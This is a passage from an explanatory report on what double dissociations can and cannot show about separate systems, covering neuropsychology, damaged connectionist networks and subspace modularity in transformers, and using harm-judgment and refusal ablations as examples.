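In an ablation experiment, the intact model serves as the extra condition. In the opening example, it scored 95 on both tasks, higher than either ablated model, and each ablated model outscored the other on one task. These results form a reversed association, but shifting the harm score could still produce one. If harm scores varied from request to request, each shift might also lower accuracy on the other task by a few points, leaving the intact model best on both. The argument fails in that case because verdict accuracy rises and then falls as the harm score increases.

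In *State trace analysis*, the name for this kind of plot, Ashby and Bamber (2022) proved that the points can lie on one rising curve exactly when no two conditions cross over. They also warned against misusing the method. An earlier reanalysis of 28 experiments on how people learn categories had found such curves in almost all of them and concluded that many of the reported dissociations had disappeared. But most of those were single dissociations, which are compatible with a rising curve. For example, Ablation P lowers the behavior score by 25 points and the judgment score by 2, and it lies on the curve.

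### Two ways to vary need not be two systems

A reversed association may show that performance varies in more than one way. It doesn't show that a separate system lies behind each.

Ashby and Bamber illustrate this with a cannonball. The amount of gunpowder and the weight of the ball determine its initial speed, and the elevation of the barrel determines its direction. Three people can accept the same equations for the flight and still disagree about what the processes are. One believes that Newton's laws explain the whole flight and says there is one process. Another counts two, one setting the speed and one setting the direction. The third also counts two, but divides the flight into vertical motion, which gravity affects, and horizontal motion, which it doesn't.

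The cannonball even produces a reversed association. Using less powder reduces both its time in the air and the distance it travels, while raising the barrel from 45 to 75 degrees increases the time but reduces the distance. This pattern does not show that the cannonball has separate systems for staying up and for traveling.

To make the question precise, Ashby and Bamber define a single-system model as one in which changing any parameter affects both tasks or neither. They then prove that such a model can reproduce almost any set of results. The construction is simple. For any two scores, take their total and their difference:

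judgment = (total + difference) / 2

behavior = (total − difference) / 2

Changing either the total or the difference alone changes both scores, so this is one system by their definition. In the opening example, the intact model has a total of 190 and a difference of 0. Ablation 1 gives 149 and −33, and ablation 2 gives 145 and 35. These two parameters describe the results exactly, and neither is specific to judgment or to behavior.

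This is a mathematical trick, and the total or the difference may not correspond to a real mechanism. But Ashby and Bamber show that a well-established single-system model of category learning can also produce every type of plot.

The one exception to their proof is a change that alters one score and leaves the other exactly the same, which no single-system model fits. Such evidence would be hard to get because experiments can't easily distinguish no effect from a tiny one, especially in a transformer, where nearly every component adds to a residual stream that both tasks use.

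Two processes can be clearly different and still be unable to work independently. Kadlec and van Rooij give an example in which one process completely determines the other. The first process has efficiency *p* and is always accompanied by a second, which contributes −*p*². One task depends only on the first process and scores *p*, while the other depends on both and scores *p* − *p*². As *p* goes from 0.2 to 0.5, both scores rise, the second from 0.16 to 0.25. As *p* goes on to 0.8, the first score keeps rising but the second falls back to 0.16. The two tasks therefore show a reversed association, even though their processes can never vary independently. To count as separate systems, each process would have to be able to work when the other is disabled.

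### Prawns, peanuts and shared systems

In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater asks us to imagine that we know nothing about the anatomy of digestion. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. By the logic of double dissociation, we might conclude that separate systems digest prawns and peanuts. In fact the same system digests both, and the difference lies in subtle chemistry.

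The allergy example is flawed because the inference assumes that damage only removes something, while an allergy adds a harmful immune reaction. Enzyme deficiencies are a better example. People who lack the enzyme lactase have trouble digesting the sugar in milk but can digest table sugar, and people who lack sucrase have the opposite problem. Each group lacks one small component, but the two sugars otherwise pass through the same stomach and intestine.

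The double dissociation correctly shows that each sugar needs something the other does not, but it wrongly suggests that the two have little in common. As Chater says, the dissociation can be as extreme as we like even when the components specific to each sugar are as small as we like.

A model could be organized in the same way. Almost all of its layers might work out what a request asks for, who could get hurt and how badly. A few heads near the end would turn the result into the word "Yes", and a few others would turn it into a refusal. Ablating each group of late heads separately could produce the results in the opening table. We could then say that judgment and behavior have separate output stages, but not that they are separate systems, because disabling the shared assessment of harm would disrupt both. To test whether a model is organized this way, a researcher would also have to ablate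 earlier components and check whether ablating any one of them impairs both tasks.

Chater also describes cases in which both tasks use all the same components. A blister on one part of the hand can ruin an athlete's javelin throw but spare the shot put, and a blister on another part can do the opposite, though both events use the whole hand. Backup strategies can produce the same pattern. Suppose people normally stand up and use their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write, while someone with injured legs can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit. The double dissociation arises because each task has a backup for a different component.

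Shallice himself raised a case of double dissociation without separate components. Two patients may each have a blind spot, one 15 degrees from the center of vision and the other 9 degrees, so that each sees what the other misses. Davies reports that Shallice thought it made little sense to assign the two positions to different subsystems, because they are parts of one continuous field.

The equivalent in a language model would be a single mechanism for recognizing harm that uses somewhat different components for different kinds of text. If the judgment test used short questions and the behavior test used long transcripts, one ablation would impair the recognition of harm in short texts and the other in long ones. The researcher would then mistake an effect of the kind of text for a separation between judging and acting. She could check for this by also asking the model to judge the long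 transcripts.

Even when a system has distinct parts, a double dissociation can suggest the wrong ones. Chater and Ganis damaged a small memory circuit of the sort computers use. The circuit has seven logic gates in two groups, one that lets letters in or blocks them and one that stores the latest letter. In one task, the circuit had to repeat each letter it received, and in the other it had to hold on to one letter and ignore the rest. Both tasks need both groups of gates. Five kinds of damage disrupted only repetition, nine disrupted only holding, and sixteen disrupted both. These results suggest separate modules for repetition and holding, which the circuit doesn't have.

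In *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, Ganis and Chater (1991) drew a general objection from cases like these. They accept that theories have to explain double dissociations, but they deny that double dissociations have any special power to reveal how a system divides into parts. They quote Shallice's admission that the inference is valid only if we also assume that double dissociations do not come from damage to non-modular systems. That assumption is the fourth premise, and making it comes close to assuming the conclusion.

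### Inference to the best explanation

Davies agrees that the inference is invalid as a deduction, but argues that neuropsychologists never needed it to be one. Teuber once wrote that "conclusive proof" required double dissociation. But the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out the inference's "logical insufficiency" in 1968, and later called it a pragmatic argument that was no less valuable for that. Coltheart also treats it as an inference to the best explanation, not the only possible one. Davies observes that people write papers called "What do double dissociations prove?" but not "What does data prove?", as if double dissociations had to meet a standard that no other evidence does.

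On this view, a double dissociation is evidence for or against particular theories, and a single dissociation can sometimes be too. K.F.'s case was a problem for the dominant theory of memory in the 1960s, even without H.M.'s. Suppose someone proposes that a language model first reaches the verdict it would state and then uses that verdict to decide whether to refuse. Ablation 1 alone, with 58 percent correct verdicts and 91 percent suitable responses, would be strong evidence against this proposal. It would still be compatible with many others, including one in which the verdict and the refusal both depend on the same earlier assessment.

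Davies uses Bayes' theorem to show how much a double dissociation can add. Let *T*₂ be the theory that there are two systems, *T*₁ the theory that there is one, and *DD* the double dissociation. Then

Pr(*T*₂ | *DD*) / Pr(*T*₁ | *DD*) = [Pr(*DD* | *T*₂) / Pr(*DD* | *T*₁)] × [Pr(*T*₂) / Pr(*T*₁)]

The last ratio is our odds, before the experiment, that there are two systems rather than one. The ratio in front of it measures how much the result should change those odds.

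In his illustration, two patients each have a lesion in one of two places in a very simple brain. If there is one system, the chance of a double dissociation is 0.001. If there are two, they may both extend over the whole brain, in which case the chance is again 0.001, or each may have its own place. In the latter case, the chance is 0.1 if the patients' lesions are in different places and zero if they are in the same place. Treating all these alternatives as equally likely, the chance given two systems is

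½ × 0.001 + ½ × (½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0) = 0.0255

The double dissociation is therefore 25.5 times as likely if there are two systems. If we also learn that the lesions are in different places, the figure rises to 50.5.

A ratio of 50.5 may still not be enough to conclude that there are two systems. If we had thought one system 100 times as likely as two, one system would still be about twice as likely.

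The extra support from different locations depends on both patients' brains having the same layout. If the second patient's systems were as likely to have swapped places as not, the ratio would drop back to 25.5. Two ablations of one model are made to the same layout, so on this point a model gives better evidence than patients do.

But researchers can also try thousands of ablations and report the pair with the clearest crossover. Suppose a single system produces a double dissociation by chance in one pair of ablations out of a thousand. If the results are independent, a researcher who tests 10,000 pairs is almost certain to find at least one. Finding one is then almost no evidence about the number of systems, because she would have expected it either way. Shallice anticipated this problem. According to Ganis and Chater, he held that a double dissociation from damage to a distributed system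 would threaten the inference only if the neurons had not been chosen by a complex procedure in order to produce it. The same restriction should apply to anyone arguing for separate systems. As a safeguard, researchers could run an equally thorough search on two tasks that almost certainly share a mechanism, such as judging harm in two differently worded sets of questions. If they found a crossover there too, the one between judgment and behavior would be much weaker evidence for separate systems.

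The defense also implies that failing to find a double dissociation is weak evidence for a single system, unless the researcher has tried several ways of dividing up the model. Davies quotes Coltheart's remark that two mental systems can be distinct even if they are not in distinct parts of the brain, in which case almost any damage would affect both. Similarly, a model's judgments and behavior could depend on different computations that use the same heads and neurons. Ablating whole heads would then never separate them, though removing particular directions from the residual stream might.

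If the inference is to the best explanation, rival explanations also have to do more than propose a single system that might produce the pattern. Davies describes how psychologists once drew theories as boxes and arrows, and a diagram with a separate box for each task was accepted almost by default because a diagram without separate boxes explained nothing. A serious rival has to show how its mechanism produces the two dissociations, how probable they are under realistic damage, and what else we should observe. The shifted harm score meets part of this standard, because it predicts which errors the model will make. Roll and colleagues point to more developed rivals in the networks of Plaut and Shallice, who showed in 1993 that graded damage can produce crossed deficits without separate modules.

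## Double dissociations in networks without separate modules

Shallice wrote in 1988 that nobody had yet produced a strong double dissociation by damaging a properly distributed network, in which the same units handle every task. If that had stayed true, a neuropsychologist who found a double dissociation could at least have ruled out such a system. Over the next decade, psychologists trained small neural networks, damaged them and reported double dissociations in several. They disagreed about whether these networks were properly distributed and whether the double dissociations revealed separate parts.

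### Distributed representation

The networks are much simpler than transformers. They consist of units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight. A unit's activity depends on the units that feed into it:

*a*ᵢ = σ(Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *a*ⱼ is the activity of unit *j*, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit *i*. The function σ turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives an activity of 0.5, and a total of 2.2 gives 0.9. Most of the networks have a layer of input units, a layer of output units and a layer of hidden units in between. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the output with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

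A network could represent 40 words with 40 hidden units, one per word. Removing a unit would then delete only that unit's word. In a distributed representation, each word is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many words. Removing one unit slightly distorts many words, usually not enough to cause an error, so performance declines gradually as the damage increases.

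A double dissociation in a network without separate modules is surprising at first. If every unit helps process every word, any damage should first affect the words that are easiest to disrupt. A larger lesion would cause more errors, but two lesions of the same size should affect the same kinds of word.

### Concrete and abstract words

People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage, make errors of meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean". They usually read concrete words better than abstract ones. One patient, PW, read 67 percent of concrete words correctly and 13 percent of abstract words. Another patient, CAV, showed the opposite pattern, reading 36 percent of concrete words and 55 percent of abstract words correctly. The obvious explanation is that the brain handles the two kinds of word separately.

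Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, reproduced both patterns in a single network, and Plaut examined the result further in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995). The network read 40 words, in pairs of one concrete and one abstract word that differed by a single letter, such as "rope" and "role". Input units representing the spelling fed 10 intermediate units, which fed 98 units that represented features of meaning, such as "made of metal" or "has duration". Concrete words had 18.2 of these features on average, and abstract words had 4.7. Further layers converted the meaning into speech sounds.

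The network also had 10 clean-up units, which received input from the meaning units and sent output back to them. Activity went around this loop several times, and each pass could bring an inexact meaning closer to one the network had learned. For example, if the letters of "deer" first activated 15 of the right features and one that belonged to "hare", the loop could fill in the missing features and suppress the wrong one.

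Plaut and Shallice removed random connections from one part of the network at a time. They tried nine levels of severity, from 5 to 70 percent of the connections, with 50 different lesions at each. Two of the results show the crossover:

| Connections removed | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of those from letters to intermediate units | 52.7% | 25.4% |
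| 70% of those from meaning units to clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

Each score is an average over 50 lesions, so a few unusual ones did not create the pattern. The first lesion was worse for abstract words and the second was worse for concrete words. A single resource that helps with both kinds of word cannot explain this.

The number of features explains this. A concrete word activates about 18 meaning units, which together send strong signals that drive most of the clean-up units close to 0 or 1. An abstract word activates only about five, and their weak signals tend to leave the clean-up units near 0.5, where they contribute little to the word's meaning. Through training, concrete words therefore come to depend heavily on the clean-up loop, while abstract words depend more on the direct pathway, which runs from the letters through the intermediate units to the meaning.

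Damage to the direct pathway distorts the first version of every word's meaning. The clean-up loop can repair the meanings of many concrete words but fewer abstract ones. Severe damage to the loop prevents this repair, so the network fails to read most concrete words but can still read many abstract words through the direct pathway alone. When Plaut and Shallice removed 40 percent or less of the loop's connections, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of word. They suggest that moderate damage removes what little support the loop gave abstract words, and harms concrete words about as much.

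They looked for signs of this division of labor in the intact network. As predicted, the clean-up units' activations were closer to 0 or 1 for concrete words than for abstract ones. But before clean-up began, the meanings of abstract words were less well organized than those of concrete words, which is the opposite of what should happen if abstract words depend more on the direct pathway.

All 40 words use both sites, and both lesions in the table caused many errors on both kinds of word, so neither site is a module for one kind. When Plaut and Shallice removed 70 percent of the connections from the letters, the network could read only 7.4 percent of concrete words and 1.5 percent of abstract ones, because letters have no other route to meaning. The network therefore has no system for concrete words that could work with the direct pathway disabled. It also has no separate stores for concrete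 and abstract words, though someone who knew only the reading scores might have proposed them.

Even the site of the damage only partly predicts the kind of deficit. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, report that in Plaut's 1995 simulations, damage to either site usually impaired the expected kind of word more, but sometimes the other kind. They repeated the experiment with a simpler network, in which letters connected directly to 113 features of meaning and those features connected to one another. They made 100 simulated patients by damaging ten copies of each of ten trained networks. Removing connections between letters and meaning usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some simulated patients had more trouble with concrete words. Removing connections among the features almost always harmed concrete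 words more.

Malharin and colleagues counted any difference in either direction as a dissociation, however small, so some of their exceptions may be too small to matter. The size of the network may explain others. A word activates only three or four letter units, so losing one connection can remove a quarter or more of the input a feature receives directly from the letters. At least for concrete words, a feature is usually connected to many more active features than active letter units, and the results of damaging the connections between features did vary less.

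### Small networks and large ones

Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks on a rule with exceptions. A typical network had eight inputs, 16 hidden units and eight outputs. For 224 of the 256 possible strings of eight binary digits, the right output was a copy of the input. The other 32 strings began with 0000 or 1111, and for these the network had to change each of the last three digits, so that 11111010 became 11111101. Scaling all the weights by the same factor caused errors on 96.9 percent of the exceptions and on none of the rule items. Removing a single hidden unit or connection could produce a dissociation in either direction:

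| Removed | Errors on rule items | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| A different hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| One connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| A different connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

Bullinaria and Chater rejected the view that the network had one mechanism for the rule and another for the exceptions, though these results appear to show that. The network had twice as many hidden units as the task required, but a few units and connections still had so much influence that losing one caused many errors. None of these units or connections performed an identifiable function on its own. Some of the errors on exceptions even affected digits that the network only had to copy.

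Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), measured the influence of one connection by dividing its contribution to a unit by the total that the unit receives:

*C* = *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ⱼ / Σₖ *w*ᵢₖ*a*ₖ

Suppose an output unit needs a total above 2.2 to give the right answer. In a small network, a total of 4 might be the sum of two contributions, 9 and −5. Removing the first leaves −5 and causes an error, while removing the second leaves 9 and does no harm. In a large network, the same total might be the sum of 100 contributions that average 0.04. Removing ten of them at random would usually leave about 3.6, which is still above 2.2. Bullinaria compared a network of 30 hidden units with one of 100, and found that many single contributions exceeded the total in the smaller network but very few did in the larger one.

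In a large enough network, the items with totals closest to the threshold fail first. Regular items end training further from the threshold because the weight changes for similar items add up, while those for an irregular item conflict with the changes for other items. If a regular item has a total of 8 and an irregular one has a total of 4, halving all the contributions leaves 4 and 2, and only the irregular item fails. This is a single dissociation, and random damage of this kind should not produce the opposite one. Bullinaria reports that the double dissociations in the small networks turned into single dissociations as the networks grew. Avoiding the chance effects of small size could take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task required.

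He later found an exception to his conclusion. Frequent practice also moves an item's total away from the threshold, so he trained networks with 100 hidden units on 200 regular and 20 irregular items and varied how often the irregular ones appeared. When they appeared about 30 times as often as the regular ones, the advantages of regularity and frequency roughly balanced. Light damage then harmed mostly regular items, and heavy damage harmed mostly irregular ones. Removing units and removing connections also caused damage at different rates, so he could find pairs of lesions that produced a crossover double dissociation in a fully distributed network.

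This works only if the balance is right, but Bullinaria argues that the right balance could occur naturally. Irregular words tend to disappear from a language or become regular unless people use them often, so the irregular words that remain tend to be common. He also warns that researchers often confuse the effects of irregularity with those of frequency.

Bullinaria rejects Plaut's network as a counterexample to inferring modules from double dissociation. In his view, the two lesion sites contribute unequally to the two kinds of word, and each lesion produces an ordinary single dissociation. The only disagreement is whether to call the sites modules, and he would prefer that everyone stop using the term.

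I think more than a word is at stake here, or would be for anyone studying judgment and behavior.

The double dissociation does show that the two sites differ. But neuropsychologists usually want a conclusion about the tasks, in this case that reading concrete words and reading abstract words depend on separate systems. That conclusion is false in Plaut's network. Someone could make the same mistake about a language model if its verdicts and actions both passed through the same two stages, but the verdicts depended more on one stage and the actions more on the other.

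### Rare results of random damage

In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) trained a network with 200 hidden units to form the plurals and past tenses of 2,626 one-syllable English words. Before damage, it was right on 99 percent of regular nouns, 97 percent of regular verbs, 90 percent of irregular verbs and 77 percent of irregular nouns. They then removed a random 3 percent of its connections and tested it again. They did this 1,065 times, always starting from the same intact network, and expressed each score as a percentage of the intact network's score.

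The lesions were all the same size, but their effects varied widely. Scores on regular verbs formed a skewed bell curve, in which most lesions caused moderate impairment and a few caused very little or a great deal. Scores on irregular nouns formed a similar curve. The two scores were only loosely correlated, so some lesions spared irregular nouns and impaired regular verbs, while others did the reverse. Juola and Plunkett also found such opposite cases for the other pairs of word types, although few lesions spared irregular verbs much more than regular verbs.

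They compare the network to a stream of patients with head injuries. Most patients have no interesting combination of symptoms, and journals report the rare cases at the edges of the distribution. Two such patients could show a double dissociation even if everyone's brain used a single mechanism for both tasks.

Some of the variation in irregular noun scores probably comes from the small number of nouns. The intact network got only 20 of them right, so each additional error lowered the score by five points. If each of the 20 had an independent 60 percent chance of still being correct after a lesion, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 11 points, and a thousand lesions would produce scores from roughly 25 to 95 percent. For the 800 or so regular verbs that the intact network got right, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of less than 2 points, so the wide spread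 in their scores must reflect real differences between lesions. Juola and Plunkett also chose to damage the network early in training, when they expected it to be most sensitive, and further training might have made extreme results rarer.

Averaging over many lesions can reveal differences between networks that are hard to see in individual cases. Some patients lose much of their knowledge of living things but keep their knowledge of objects such as tools, and others show the reverse. Thomas and de Wet (1999), in *Stochastic double dissociations in distributed models of semantic memory*, compared a fully distributed network with one that had partly separate channels for perceptual and functional features. They gave each network 1,000 random lesions. On average, a double dissociation appeared only in the network with separate channels, and only if living and nonliving things depended on the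 channels to different degrees. But when they selected rare lesions, they found double dissociations in both networks.

### Specialization that a network has learned

A network that starts without separate parts can develop them during training. In *Functional localization and double dissociations*, Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) asked whether lesions reveal this specialization. They trained 20 networks on Bullinaria and Chater's copying task and silenced each of the 16 hidden units in turn. In an average network, 4.8 units mattered more for the exceptions, 3.9 mattered more for the rule items, and 4.8 mattered about equally for both. Silencing the remaining 2.6 caused no errors.

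Before damaging the networks, Medler and colleagues also recorded what the units responded to. In the network they describe in detail, ten units responded to single digits, and silencing them generally impaired performance on the rule items. Three units responded to the patterns that marked an exception, and silencing those impaired performance on the exceptions. The other three showed no clear pattern in their responses, and silencing them had little effect. A statistical measure of how specialized each unit was accounted for 78 percent of the variation in the number of errors.

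The correspondence was less exact in a second task, in which a network with nine hidden units classified short logical arguments. Silencing one unit caused 192 errors on arguments of the form "not both … and" and none on others. Silencing another caused errors only on arguments with "if … then". In the intact network, the second unit also responded to "not both … and", although the lesions suggest that each unit handled only one form of argument. Silencing the second unit alone did not reveal its role in "not both … and" arguments, just as the total effect of ablating a component in a transformer can be smaller than the component's direct effect.

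Medler and colleagues conclude that a network must have some specialization to show a double dissociation. Their networks were small enough for single units to have a large influence, so the result may not apply to larger ones. In *Stochastic approaches to understanding dissociations in inflectional morphology*, Plunkett and Bandelow disagree, arguing that double dissociations can arise when tasks share resources. The results from the logic task support the more limited conclusion that lesions can give an incomplete picture of specialization even where it exists.

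### When damage changes how intact parts work

Inferring separate modules from a double dissociation also requires that the undamaged parts keep working as before. The neuropsychologist Martha Farah called this the locality assumption and argued in 1994 that it fails when the parts of a system constantly exchange signals. A lesion in one part then changes the input to the others, which may behave abnormally even though they are undamaged.

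Farah (1994), in *Interactions on the interactive brain*, used several simulations to defend this view against published commentaries. One was a model of knowledge about living and nonliving things that she built with James McClelland in 1991. Its memory had units for visual features, such as shape, and units for functional features, such as what a thing is used for. Knowledge of living things depended mostly on the visual units, while knowledge of nonliving things depended more evenly on both. The two kinds of unit were connected, so activity in one supported activity in the other.

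Damage to the visual units impaired knowledge of living things more than knowledge of nonliving things, and damage to the functional units produced the reverse pattern. Neither part of the memory was specific to living or nonliving things. Visual damage also impaired functional knowledge of living things, although the functional units were intact.

To see how this can happen, suppose a functional unit needs eight points of support to become active. For "dog", it receives 12 points from visual units and one from another functional unit. For "hammer", it receives six from each. If a lesion removes half of the visual support, the unit receives 6 + 1 = 7 points for "dog" and stays off, but it receives 3 + 6 = 9 for "hammer" and still becomes active. Someone testing the damaged model might conclude that the lesion had destroyed a store of functional facts about animals. These numbers are invented,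 and the actual model used graded activity over many units.

In a commentary on Farah's argument, *Parallel distributed-processing challenges the strong modularity hypothesis, not the locality assumption*, Plaut (1994) objected that she had challenged the wrong assumption. They disagree about whether an intact part, such as the functional unit in the calculation, still works normally. The unit still needs eight points and adds up its input in the same way, so in one sense it works as before, but it gives a different output for "dog". A researcher can infer the damaged part's function from the errors only if the intact parts keep giving their normal outputs, and the model shows that they may not.

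Medler and colleagues also object that Farah's models contain specialized parts from the start, so the models cannot show that a double dissociation can occur without any specialization. Thomas and de Wet's averages suggest that the separate channels are necessary in this case. The model is a better argument against inferring a system's parts from the tasks that damage impairs. Its parts separate visual from functional features, but the patients' scores suggest a division between living and nonliving things.

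### From small networks to transformers

A trained transformer shares some of these problems and avoids others. For example, patients relearn after brain damage, which can exaggerate a dissociation, but an ablated model does not relearn. When Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a network that read single words and then retrained it, a small difference in performance between types of word grew into a strong dissociation.

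The changes that Farah described can still occur in a transformer, but they are easier to trace. In her model, signals could pass back and forth between parts. While a transformer computes one token, signals pass only from earlier layers to later ones, so ablating a component can alter the components after it but not those before it.

Larger networks only partly avoid the accidental dissociations that Bullinaria and Chater found among 16 hidden units. The models that Li and Subramani studied have hundreds of thousands of feed-forward neurons each, so removing a few at random should rarely cause one. But the models have far fewer attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and one of these may contribute a large share of an answer's score. Researchers can check this by dividing a component's direct effect by the total score, which is a version of Bullinaria's ratio. The head that contributed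 0.5 to a logit of 2.0 has a ratio of 0.25. If the components in an ablation have ratios that large, the model is not fully distributed for that answer.

The choice of test items also matters. Bullinaria's crossover came from a balance between how regular the items were and how often the network had practiced them. If a language model has seen many short questions about right and wrong in training but few long tasks like those in the behavior test, damage may affect the two scores differently for that reason alone.

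The method of damage can also affect which ability is impaired more. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) compares several methods in two published models. In a model of routine actions, all of them had equivalent effects except scaling down the weights, which Bullinaria had used as a smooth substitute for removing connections. In a model of knowledge about animals and artifacts, adding noise to the weights impaired the naming of animals more, while cutting connections impaired naming in general. With a different set of training items, cutting connections impaired the naming of artifacts more. *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization* (McClelland and Lupyan, 2003) describes a single network in which different anomalies produce contrasting deficits with regular and irregular verbs. Researchers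 who find a double dissociation after replacing the activations of one group of components with zeros and those of another with averages should therefore check that it remains when they use the same method for both.

Juola and Plunkett damaged connections at random. If researchers instead rank every head in a transformer by how much more its ablation harms judgment than behavior, and then report the two ends of the list, they are deliberately selecting the extremes. Suppose 1,000 ablations impair judgment and behavior equally on average, and the gap between the two impairments follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of eight points. The most extreme ablation in each direction will typically have a gap of about 26 points.

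Testing the chosen ablations on new prompts would remove the part of the gap that came from luck in the first set of prompts, but any gap that comes from the model itself would remain. In Juola and Plunkett's network, a lesion that happened to hit the connections most important for regular verbs would probably impair a new sample of regular verbs too. To interpret two extreme ablations, readers need to know how many ablations the researchers tried and how the gaps were distributed across all of them.

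## What counts as a separate system inside one transformer

Plaut and Shallice could identify the parts of their network, such as the clean-up loop, because they had built them in. The designers of a transformer lay out its heads, neurons and layers but don't assign any of them to judgment or behavior. Before asking whether one system can work with the other disabled, we have to decide what counts as a system in a transformer. It could be a set of neurons, a subspace of the residual stream, or a circuit, which is a small network of connected heads and feed-forward blocks. A model can have separate systems in one of these senses and not in another.

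### Two functions in the same neurons

Suppose two neurons carry all the information a model needs to judge a request and respond to it. Let *j* be 1 if the model will call the request harmful and −1 if it will call it harmless. Let *b* be 1 if it will refuse and −1 if it will comply. The first neuron's activity is *j* + *b* and the second's is *j* − *b*.

| Verdict | Action | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
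|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuse | 2 | 0 |
| Harmful | Comply | 0 | 2 |
| Harmless | Refuse | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless | Comply | −2 | 0 |

Later layers add the two activities to get the verdict (a positive sum means "harmful") and subtract the second from the first to get the action (a positive difference means refusal). If either result is zero, the model picks that output at random.

Setting neuron 1 to zero destroys both outputs in the first and last rows and changes nothing in the middle two. If the four rows are equally common, the model keeps its original verdict 75 percent of the time and its original action 75 percent of the time. Setting neuron 2 to zero has the same effect on the middle two rows. Neither neuron is specialized, and ablating either one produces no dissociation.

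Now suppose a researcher ablates the direction (1, 1) instead. The first row changes from (2, 0) to (1, −1). Its sum is now zero, but its difference is still 2, so the model still refuses. Every other row's sum also becomes zero while its difference stays the same, so verdicts fall to chance and actions don't change. Ablating (1, −1) does the reverse. The two directions are at right angles, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one axis for verdicts and one for actions.

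Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn this idea into a hierarchy. They multiply a network's internal vector *h* by a matrix *Q* and divide the result into three blocks:

*Qh* = [*z*_A, *z*_B, *z*_rest]

The first block should contain what function A needs, the second what function B needs, and the third everything else. To ablate a block, they set it to zero and convert the vector back with the inverse of *Q*. The level of the hierarchy depends on which matrices they allow:

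- **Unit-level modularity:** *Q* can only reorder the neurons, so the two functions must use different ones.
- **Orthogonal modularity:** *Q* can rotate the axes, which preserves all lengths and angles.
- **Linear modularity:** *Q* can be any invertible matrix that doesn't distort the space too much.

Each level includes the one before it. The third level adds functions whose directions are not at right angles. If verdicts lay along (1, 0) and actions along (1, 1), no rotation could line up perpendicular axes with both, but a linear map could make the two directions perpendicular.

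Distortion is limited by capping the matrix's condition number, the ratio between the most and the least that it stretches any direction. In two dimensions, making two directions at an angle θ perpendicular takes a condition number of at least cot(θ/2). This minimum is 1 if they are already perpendicular, 2.4 if they are 45 degrees apart and about 115 if they are one degree apart. Without a cap, two nearly identical directions could count as separate systems.

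### Measuring the dissociation

Saha and colleagues score each division of a network with a double dissociation index. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the losses of accuracy that the two ablations cause on the tasks they target, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ the losses they cause on the other task:

index = max(min(*s*₁, *s*₂) − max(*c*₁, *c*₂), 0)

In the report's opening example, the first ablation lowers the judgment score by 37 points and the behavior score by 4, and the second lowers the behavior score by 40 points and the judgment score by 5. The index is 0.37 − 0.05 = 0.32.

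A high index does not establish separate systems, because it measures the size of a double dissociation, which can have other explanations. For example, the shifted harm score gives an index of 0.50 even though it is a single quantity that underlies both verdicts and actions.

Saha and colleagues calculated the index for recurrent networks, in which the units' activity at one moment feeds into their activity at the next. Each network had 256 units and learned 11 simple tasks. They mainly compared responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with reporting the stronger of two stimuli, two tasks that share no computation. Some networks used the softplus function to turn a unit's input into activity, and others used tanh, which keeps activity between −1 and 1.

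| Division of the network | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Individual units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces after a bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, 74 percent of units varied mostly with one task or the other, and ablating the two groups of units was enough to separate the tasks. Only 30 percent of units in the tanh networks did so. Searching for a better assignment of units raised the tanh index only to 0.08, but rotating the axes raised it to 0.37. Ablating only units would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that a tanh network has no separable parts.

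The softplus column also shows that the search is imperfect. Every rotation is an allowed linear map, so the best linear map must score at least as high as the best rotation. But the search found a linear map that scored 0.70 and a rotation that scored 0.73. A low index can therefore mean that the search missed a good division.

Ten other tanh networks saw colored, moving stimuli and had to report either the motion or the color, depending on a cue. No reordering or rotation separated these tasks, but a linear map did:

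| Ablated | Correct on motion | Correct on color |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Color subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Guessing would give 50 percent, so removing the motion subspace almost eliminated the ability to report motion. The last row matters for the definition of a separate system because motion and color can each work without the other's subspace, but both depend on the rest of the network. The digestion of milk sugar and the digestion of table sugar are separate in the same way.

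In the same networks, an older method found one axis that explained 77 percent of the variance in the strength of the motion signal, and another that predicted color about as well. Ablating either axis changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the networks could do the task without the information on that axis.

### Whether the search can fail

If a search were flexible enough to separate any two functions, finding separate subspaces would be no evidence of separate systems. Saha and colleagues tested for this in several ways.

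First, they tried to separate tasks that overlap. One pair consisted of comparing two stimuli and making the same comparison with a delay between the stimuli. In the other pair, the second task was to make the comparison while ignoring a distracting input. Across all the linear maps they tried, the highest index for either pair was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks.

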